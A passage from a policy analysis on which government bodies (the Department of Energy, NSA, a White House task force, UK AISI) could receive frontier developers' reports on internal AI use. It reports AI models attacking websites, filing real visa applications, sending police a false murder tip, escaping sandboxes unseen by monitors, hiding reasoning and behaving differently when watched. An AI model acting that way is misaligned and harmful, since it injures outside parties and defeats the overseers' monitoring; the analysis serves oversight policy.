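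The White House was another obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune said guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, but President Trump saw no role for Congress. Trump's position affects the choice of recipient as well as a bill's chances, because a Secretary of Commerce serving a President opposed to AI regulation might receive every power in the FRONTIER Act and seldom use it.

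Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents six principles for laws and executive action. They include a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026). *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) also describes new disclosure rules. CAISI would be a natural choice for the testing because it already does that work. The disclosures could go to CAISI or to an official with more authority, but either would need a statute to compel companies to answer questions.

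## The Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The Department of Energy is the civilian department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its laboratories design the warheads, and their staff have spent decades protecting those designs from foreign governments. In 2025 two senators proposed that AI developers give the department their models.

### Weapons laboratories and classified computers

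The department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work mainly on weapons and belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Many scientists at these three labs already hold security clearances. The labs also have classified supercomputers, which they use to simulate nuclear weapons because the country stopped explosive tests in 1992.

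A weapons laboratory could therefore run a developer's unreleased model on a classified machine alongside the government's own weapons data, without either leaving the building. CAISI has to arrange classified settings with other agencies, and the state offices have nothing similar. Laboratory staff already follow need-to-know rules, which the staff of an emergency office would have to learn.

The department has also had security failures. Congress created the NNSA in 1999 after fears that China had stolen warhead designs. In July 2025 hackers got into the agency's network through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, apparently without reaching classified material. An internal-use summary would be a company's trade secret but not automatically classified, so the department would have to choose to keep it on its better-protected machines.

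Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so most of the scientists who would read a report are not federal employees. A law that let only federal employees read the reports would exclude the department's best-qualified readers.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

The NNSA has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. Its specialists first tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

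After a year of these tests, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. On hundreds of invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did less well on real conversations, flagging some harmless ones by mistake when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program that reviewed flagged conversations together had to correct these mistakes. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

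The NNSA and Anthropic each had information that they could not show the other. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that left out what it had to keep classified, and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations so that it did not have to share its users' real ones. This worked well for the classifier, but invented data would not help the department check a report on internal use. If a company reported that its staff check one in five of a model's results, the department could confirm the figure only from the company's real logs.

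### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a seven-year Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would test how likely models are to cause "adverse AI incidents." These include loss of control and scheming, in which a model deceives people about its abilities or tries to get around their oversight.

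Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part. On request, they would give the Secretary whatever the program needed, which could include a model's code, weights, training data and details of how the company trained it. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Neither CAISI nor any of the three state offices can demand a model.

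The act covers some internal research. As in Romney's 2024 bill, the ban on deployment does not affect internal use. But the duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could ask for an unreleased model and measure how well it does AI research. Such tests are clearly within the act's purpose, because the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight that covers models' "automated AI development capabilities."

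A company might argue that the act covers only models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," and that it will never sell the model in question. The Secretary would usually have a good reply, since developers intend to sell most of the models they train. The company's argument is strongest for a model it builds only for its own research.

A bigger weakness is that the department would have to know what to ask for. The act requires no periodic summaries or incident reports. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would fit the act's definition of loss of control, which includes a model acting against its instructions, yet OpenAI would not have had to tell the department about it. The items the Secretary may request also describe the model rather than the work the company gives it. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could try asking for research logs, but the company could respond that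 testing a model does not require knowing who checks its work.

A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that the department had found dangerous in testing, or go on using it internally.

The act also has no public-records exemption or need-to-know rule. The general exemptions for classified information and trade secrets would probably protect most of the material. But if the Secretary collected the weights of several companies' best models, the department would hold one of the world's most valuable targets for theft. The act authorizes no money and sets no security standard for storing the weights.

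Developers would have another reason to be guarded. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would draw up options for the government, "including potential nationalization." A company that reported rapid progress in automating its research would be giving the government evidence for nationalizing it. Its lawyers would probably hand over only what the Secretary requested.

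The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, after AI agents had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its recess, which lasted past the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Like the Commerce bills, the act will lapse in January unless it becomes law before then.

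### A smaller role in most 2026 proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied the Hawley and Blumenthal program almost word for word into a much longer 2026 draft, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (U.S. Congress). Most other proposals from that year give the department less to do.

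| Proposal | The department's role | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, Title VI | Run a compulsory evaluation program | Loss of control, scheming, weapons and other risks, including automated AI development |
| Blackburn draft, section 912 | Run voluntary testbeds (facilities for trying out models) with NIST | Mainly security weaknesses, hacking and weapons risks |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Set up AI security testbeds with NIST | Models' capabilities and weaknesses |
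| ATOMIC Act | Run a compulsory nuclear evaluation program | Nuclear risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | None named | Advanced hacking abilities |

Under the Great American AI Act, which makes CAISI the recipient, the department would only help to build the testbeds, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, in July. It would have the national laboratories test models from developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The department would report to Congress within a year and annually after that. The bill covers scheming only when it relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities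 or stockpiles (KSL, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). It would not cover a model that deceived its developer about a training experiment.

President Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which consult NIST. The Department of Energy has classified computers, but it could join only under a general phrase about other agencies.

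Congress has also restricted AI spending by the NNSA, the weapons side of the department. A December 2025 law, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, allows the NNSA to spend its money for AI research, programs and computing only on its nuclear security missions. Testing whether Claude helps someone build a nuclear bomb clearly falls within those missions, but testing whether an unreleased model can run its developer's training experiments probably does not.

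The law allows two ways around this. Congress can create a wider national security AI program elsewhere in the department or in another agency. The weapons laboratories can also support such a program for a body outside the department, if that body pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with their nuclear mission.

### The Genesis Mission

The department does badly on independence because it has a mandate to promote AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page describes the mission's purpose as securing American "technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence."

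The department would receive reports from companies that are also its partners. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). If the department depends on these contributions, it may hesitate to tell Congress that one of the contributors has lost track of what its models are doing.

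Darío Gil directs the Genesis Mission and is also the department's Under Secretary for Science. In November 2026 he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute matters because laboratory scientists whose budgets depended on Genesis would have a reason not to upset its partners.

Genesis could also change how officials read a report. At its launch with industry, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that it would help American scientists "automate experiment design." Officials who urge their own scientists to work this way may see the earlier example report, in which a model runs half of a lab's experiments, as a success to copy. But laboratory staff who use research agents daily will learn how the agents fail, and could ask better questions than a bank examiner would.

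### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has made one body responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. The AEC subsidized early commercial reactors while it decided whether reactors were safe enough to license.

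The Atomic Energy Commission had skilled scientists. In 1964 and 1965, researchers at its Brookhaven laboratory updated a 1957 study of severe reactor accidents and found that the damage could be far worse than the earlier estimate. The commission did not publish the work, and the public saw it only in 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems in new reactors. By then many people no longer trusted the commission to judge an industry it was trying to build.

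Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, development and weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The department is therefore the successor to the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear technology. Giving it the job of judging AI developers would recreate, for AI, the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974.

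The comparison with the AEC has limits. The AEC could approve or refuse a reactor, so a biased decision could allow an unsafe plant next to a town. A body that receives reports has less power, and its bias would matter less if somebody else read the same reports. The AEC also worked on a technology that the government had invented, whereas AI companies know more about frontier models than any agency does. The department is therefore less able than the AEC was to overrule a developer, and more likely to accept the developer's account.

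The Brookhaven study is the closest parallel. A confidential report on automated research could disappear just as easily, since nobody outside would know it existed. Sending a copy to Congress would help but might not be enough. The joint congressional committee that oversaw the AEC was as enthusiastic about nuclear power as the commission was.

Separating regulation from promotion also takes time to work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many AEC staff. If Congress started an AI program in the Department of Energy and later moved it out, the program might keep the department's habits.

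A program inside the NNSA would have some protection from Genesis. By law, the agency's employees answer to its administrator and the Secretary of Energy, so Gil could not give them orders. But the agency is the part of the department that Congress has confined to nuclear work, and it also participates in Genesis. The Secretary would still be responsible for both the program and Genesis.

### Nuclear physics and automated AI research

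The NNSA succeeded with Anthropic because the agency's specialists had knowledge that the company lacked. They know which facts bring someone closer to a nuclear bomb, so they can recognize a dangerous answer. With automated AI research, the developer has the advantage because it knows which experiments matter and how its monitoring works. No agency has a secret list of warning signs to compare with the developer's report.

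Some of the laboratories' other skills apply to AI better than their physics does. Staff who allocate supercomputer time would know to ask what share of a company's computing the model's experiments use. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's judgments about warheads that nobody is allowed to test by detonation. Two laboratories could similarly assess the same unreleased model separately, and an official would learn from any disagreement.

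The laboratories would have more trouble judging a company's monitoring, which requires experience training frontier models and testing them for deception. They have many machine-learning researchers, but most apply AI to problems in science.

The department would be more useful as a testing contractor than as the recipient of the reports. CAISI or another agency could receive and interpret them, and pay a weapons laboratory to test a model when a report was worrying. The 2025 law appears to allow this. The agency would also need permission to show the laboratory the company's report. Section 912 of Blackburn's draft would prevent that, because it has the department run the testbeds with NIST but lets only NIST and the company see the company's confidential material.

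## Intelligence and defense agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. If a developer reported a suspicious intrusion, the NSA could search foreign communications to find out who was behind it, which none of the civilian offices could do. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which AI models need special testing. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House task force on AI. Neither step requires developers to report on their internal research.

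### What the agencies could do with a report

An NSA analyst could compare the earlier example report, in which an unreleased model runs half of a lab's training experiments, with what the agency knows about labs in China. If intercepted messages showed a Chinese company giving its AI agents a growing share of its research, the American lab's experience would help the analyst estimate how much faster the company might progress. None of the state offices could make that comparison, and CAISI could do so only with intelligence from other agencies. But the comparison would not show whether the American lab is being careful, and an analyst who tracks foreign rivals might overlook the fact that its staff check only one result in five.

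The agencies could also warn a developer that a foreign government was trying to spy on it. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. Google discovered his uploads of company files more than a year after they began. An agency watching the Chinese companies might have noticed sooner. It could recognize a threat more easily if it knew which unreleased models a lab had and who had access to them. Such warnings are often vague, because a precise one can reveal how the agency learned of the threat.

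Knowing which models a lab has would also help the agencies protect model weights. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum ordering them to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Officials including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the NSA's chief, General Joshua Rudd, are to develop protective measures with "willing private-sector companies," according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The measures are meant to stop both theft and imitation. A rival can imitate a public model by training its own on the public model's answers, but it cannot do that with a model that only the developer's staff can use, so theft is the bigger threat to internal models.

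A developer could get this help without sending the NSA its full summaries. The agency would need to know where the most valuable weights are and how the company guards them, but not how well people supervise the model's experiments. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar division, in which CAISI's staff would learn about companies' internal research and intelligence agencies would have a narrower role.

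### The NSA's center and the June order

The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help government agencies and defense contractors use AI securely. In October 2024 President Biden told the center to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. The center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, helped write the voluntary guidance on AI incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026.

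Trump's June order builds on that testing. According to its text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." The order does not list skill at AI research as a criterion, but the models that are best at it will often qualify anyway, because hacking and AI research both depend heavily on writing code.

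Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, so the NSA might learn of some models long before the public does. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Whatever its length, the access period is tied to a planned release, so a developer that keeps a model for its own research has no reason to begin it.

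The whole arrangement is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also promises to protect what companies share, including through confidentiality rules and safeguards against misuse by government insiders.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for software flaws that AI systems find. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about such flaws and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer could tell this group about flaws in hospital software without mentioning that the model that found them also writes most of the developer's training code.

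### The September accord and the Clayton task force

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that they committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord covers oversight by company boards. It is voluntary but "morally binding," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

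On October 4, Trump announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had been director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, for less than three months. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he has experience with how companies disclose bad news when a government requires it. The appointment put an intelligence official in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

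Clayton leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Its members also include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force is charged with promoting American AI. Trump told it to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is also supposed to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

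The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if the period began with Trump's announcement. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which would make the deadline February 12. The task force's report would be a natural place to name a recipient for developers' reports on their internal research.

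At its October 15 meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability," which could include how labs supervise their research agents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

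### What companies now have to report

The task force's first demand for reports followed a disclosure by Anthropic. During a test, one of its models was supposed to practice filling out a copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 visa applications in May and August. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

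Anthropic told the government about these incidents in early October. The task force's leaders replied publicly that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that doing so "is not optional." According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), they did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their models break out of a test. A company that said nothing might therefore not break any reporting rule, although the task force can put political pressure on it and Ferguson's commission can sue over deceptive business practices.

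A few days later, the task force assigned Michael to design a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Under the October guidance, companies share incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Suppose an engineer discovers that a research agent had a password that would have let it copy the lab's best model, and cancels the password before the agent uses it. No law discussed so far would clearly require the company to report this, though the guidance would encourage it to. Near-misses are the closest any of these arrangements comes to covering everyday internal research.

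| Arrangement | What companies give | Who gets it | Does it cover internal research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Voluntary access to models with advanced hacking abilities | The federal government; the NSA's director decides which models qualify | No |
| September accord | Promises about controls, audits and board oversight | No regular reports to a government body | No |
| October guidance | Voluntary notices of control incidents and near-misses | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Only when something goes wrong or nearly does |
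| Task force's demand | Immediate notice of incidents | The task force, until Michael's system is ready | Only when something goes wrong |

Under all four, a company could hand most of its research to AI agents and have nothing to report, as long as the agents caused no trouble.

In November the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as relief for companies harmed by AI-driven cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes it as relief for AI companies and says that Michael's reporting rules were still in development. If the relief covers only victims, Hugging Face could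 use it after an attack by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI could not.

On December 3 the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors could learn a great deal about internal use. But the accord is not binding, so companies could probably decide how much of the auditors' findings the government sees.

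### Secrecy from Congress and the public

The NSA does very well on secrecy. Its staff work on classified networks under need-to-know rules, and a 1959 law lets the agency refuse freedom-of-information requests about its activities. But it has still lost important secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a huge number of its documents. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of its hacking tools, and other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A developer's report would be safer at the NSA than at Cal OES, but it would not be completely safe.

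Critics worry more that the NSA would keep reports from people who ought to see them. An analysis that combined a company's summary with intercepted messages would be classified, and it might be the only explanation of why the summary mattered. A specialist at CAISI without the right clearance could read the company's summary but not the government's analysis of it.

If an intelligence agency received the reports, Congress would get some information, because intelligence agencies must by law keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed about their activities. But those committees meet mostly behind closed doors, and the commerce and science committees write most of the AI bills.

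Supporters of a larger role for the agencies can reply that Congress could require briefings for all the relevant committees and an annual public summary. Both would help, but the agency would still decide what to leave out of the summary, and outsiders could not tell whether it had removed a secret source or an embarrassing warning. Reports that went first to a civilian agency would at least exist in an unclassified form.

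### Intelligence work at home

The United States limits what intelligence agencies may do inside the country, partly because of a secret arrangement between the NSA and three telegraph companies. From 1945 to 1975, the companies willingly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including many that Americans had sent, without court approval. After a Senate investigation exposed the practice, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which generally requires a court order before an agency can target someone in the United States for surveillance.

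A summary of how many experiments a model runs contains little about anyone's private life, and the developer would provide it directly. The privacy risk would grow if the NSA asked for evidence, because logs of what an AI agent did can include employees' messages, and logs of a model's public use can include customers' questions. The NSA would then hold Americans' private communications obtained without a court order.

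Handling these reports may also fall outside the agencies' missions. The law bars the CIA from exercising police powers or internal security functions. The NSA mainly gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. Warning a lab about Chinese hackers fits that work well, but judging whether a California company checks enough of its model's results does not.

In June the White House stressed that AI should not be used for unlawful surveillance, according to the Miami Herald. People disagree about which surveillance is lawful, which weakens that assurance. Congress could settle the question for these reports by barring the NSA from using them to investigate individuals and requiring that raw logs stay at a civilian agency.

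### Pressure for military use

In his June 5 memorandum, Trump also told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An official who had just received that instruction might read a developer's report mainly as a list of tools to acquire. If the report described an unreleased model that was better at hacking than anything on the market, the official might first ask how soon the government could use it.

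The NSA has faced a similar conflict over software flaws for years. It protects American networks, so it wants companies to fix flaws, but it also breaks into foreign networks, which is easier when flaws remain unfixed. The government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to reveal. If a lab reported that its research agent had escaped a test by using an unknown flaw in common software, part of the agency would want to tell the software's maker that day, while another part might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. A lab that foresaw this could report the escape but omit the technical details that other labs need to prevent similar escapes.

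The military has a legitimate interest in knowing what American models can do, especially if foreign models may soon do the same. It can learn a lot as an ordinary customer, but only about the models a company chooses to offer. Reports on internal use cover models that the company has decided not to offer anyone.

Congress could restrict the reports to safety and security uses, much as it restricts census answers to statistical uses. But it could also lift the restriction later. In 1942 Congress lifted the census's confidentiality rules for the war, and the Census Bureau then gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. A restriction on AI reports would probably come under the most pressure in a conflict with China, when the military would most want to use the reports.

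### Foreign customers

American technology companies have lost foreign trust before over their dealings with the NSA. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program that collected users' data from companies including Google and Microsoft. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of concerns about American surveillance.

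A German hospital that uses an American model might therefore worry if the model's developer reported to the NSA every quarter. The worry would be mostly mistaken, because an internal-use summary describes the developer's own research and need not mention customers. Publishing the blank form would show the hospital which questions the agency asks, but it would not prove that the developer gave the agency nothing else, and a European competitor's sales staff would point this out.

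Incident reports could cause more trouble with foreign governments. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized. If it had notified the NSA immediately but still waited a month to tell Australia, a close American ally, Australia would have had reason to be angry with Washington as well as the company. A rule that sends reports to an intelligence agency should also require the developer to tell the victim directly.

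### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys AI from some of the companies that would report to it, and in 2026 it was in court with one of them, Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems.

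Courts have disagreed about the designation, which rests on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

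That argument creates a problem for anyone who wants the Pentagon to receive reports on internal use. A good report explains how the company controls its models, which might include engineers' ability to change a model's behavior within hours, forbid certain uses and shut the model down mid-task. A safety regulator would find this reassuring, but a Pentagon lawyer could cite it as evidence that the company might interfere with a model the military relied on. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep that part of the report as short as possible, although it would be the most useful part for safety.

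Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. The Pentagon could also use such reports in contract negotiations, where knowing about a supplier's recent failures would give it an advantage. It would also learn about the supplier's competitors. If OpenAI's summary described a much stronger unreleased model, the department could negotiate harder with Anthropic.

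The independence test misses this conflict because it covers only mandates to promote the industry, and the Pentagon has no general duty to help the AI industry grow. But the Pentagon wants to buy powerful models with few conditions attached, and a company's report of a danger may be a reason for more conditions. Officials could resent the report or suspect the company of exaggerating the danger to strengthen its position in the dispute.

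So far the dispute has not stopped Anthropic from reporting incidents. The company signed the accord four days after it lost in the appeals court, and less than two weeks later it reported that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the company would be as open about its internal research. The incidents had affected a federal department and a police force, so other people might have discovered them anyway, whereas nobody outside the company would discover that its staff had fallen behind in checking a model's experiments.

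The government's response to Anthropic's disclosure may also discourage future disclosures. The task force publicly described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems," and warned all companies that it would not tolerate late notice. Some anger was reasonable, since one model had sent police a false tip about a murder. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a less visible problem would consider how the government had treated Anthropic.

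Michael, who is designing the labs' reporting system, is an undersecretary in the department that Anthropic is fighting in court. If he sends the reports to the Pentagon, Anthropic will have to describe its failures to its opponent in that case. He could reduce the conflict by having a civilian agency receive the reports first and pass the NSA only what the NSA needs to protect the models or warn of espionage. Officials who buy AI for the military and lawyers who defend the designation would then have no access to the reports.

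## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI with roughly eight times the budget, about $80 million a year. It tests frontier models, most of them American, before release and publishes many of its findings. Like CAISI, it cannot require a developer to hand anything over.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023, the same month he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security." Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It has continued to work on the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

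The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham split that department's work among other departments in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government.

AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), counted over a hundred technical experts there, more than twice as many as CAISI's budget could pay for. AISI's 2025 job advertisements offered most technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though private companies pay more.

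The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. They also wrote Inspect, free software for testing models, which other countries' institutes now use.

### Testing whether monitors still work

A lab that lets a model run its experiments often has a second model watch it. This monitor reads the first model's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The institute's December 2 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), calls a system monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

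In May the institute had warned that such oversight was likely to get harder, based on 25 expert interviews described in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Taylor and colleagues then measured the problem while testing models before release, and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results of three tests. Each suggests a question for a developer that reports on its own monitoring.

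| What the institute tested | What it found | What it could ask a developer |
|---|---|---|
| How hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out its steps | GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the best earlier model had reached about six | Does your monitoring rely on reading the model's reasoning? |
| Whether a model can leave certain content out of its written reasoning when told to | Recent models did this better than older ones, but rarely kept it up over tens of thousands of words | Has anyone compared the model's reasoning with what it went on to do? |
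| Whether a model can break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment) without alerting a monitor that sees only its actions | In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts; earlier models had stayed below 15% | How many escapes does your monitor catch when your own staff stage them? |

The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute concluded that monitoring is still useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

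The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. If a model behaves better under monitoring, its good results in a monitored test are weaker evidence of how it behaves in parts of a lab that nobody monitors.

The developer in the earlier example report had seen "no attempt to evade monitoring." A member of Taylor's team would want to know how often the monitor misses staged escapes, because the statement would be worth very little if the monitor missed nearly half of them.

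### An accident in the institute's own tests

The institute has also lost control of a model. In a hacking test, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then their normal practice, and had switched off Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

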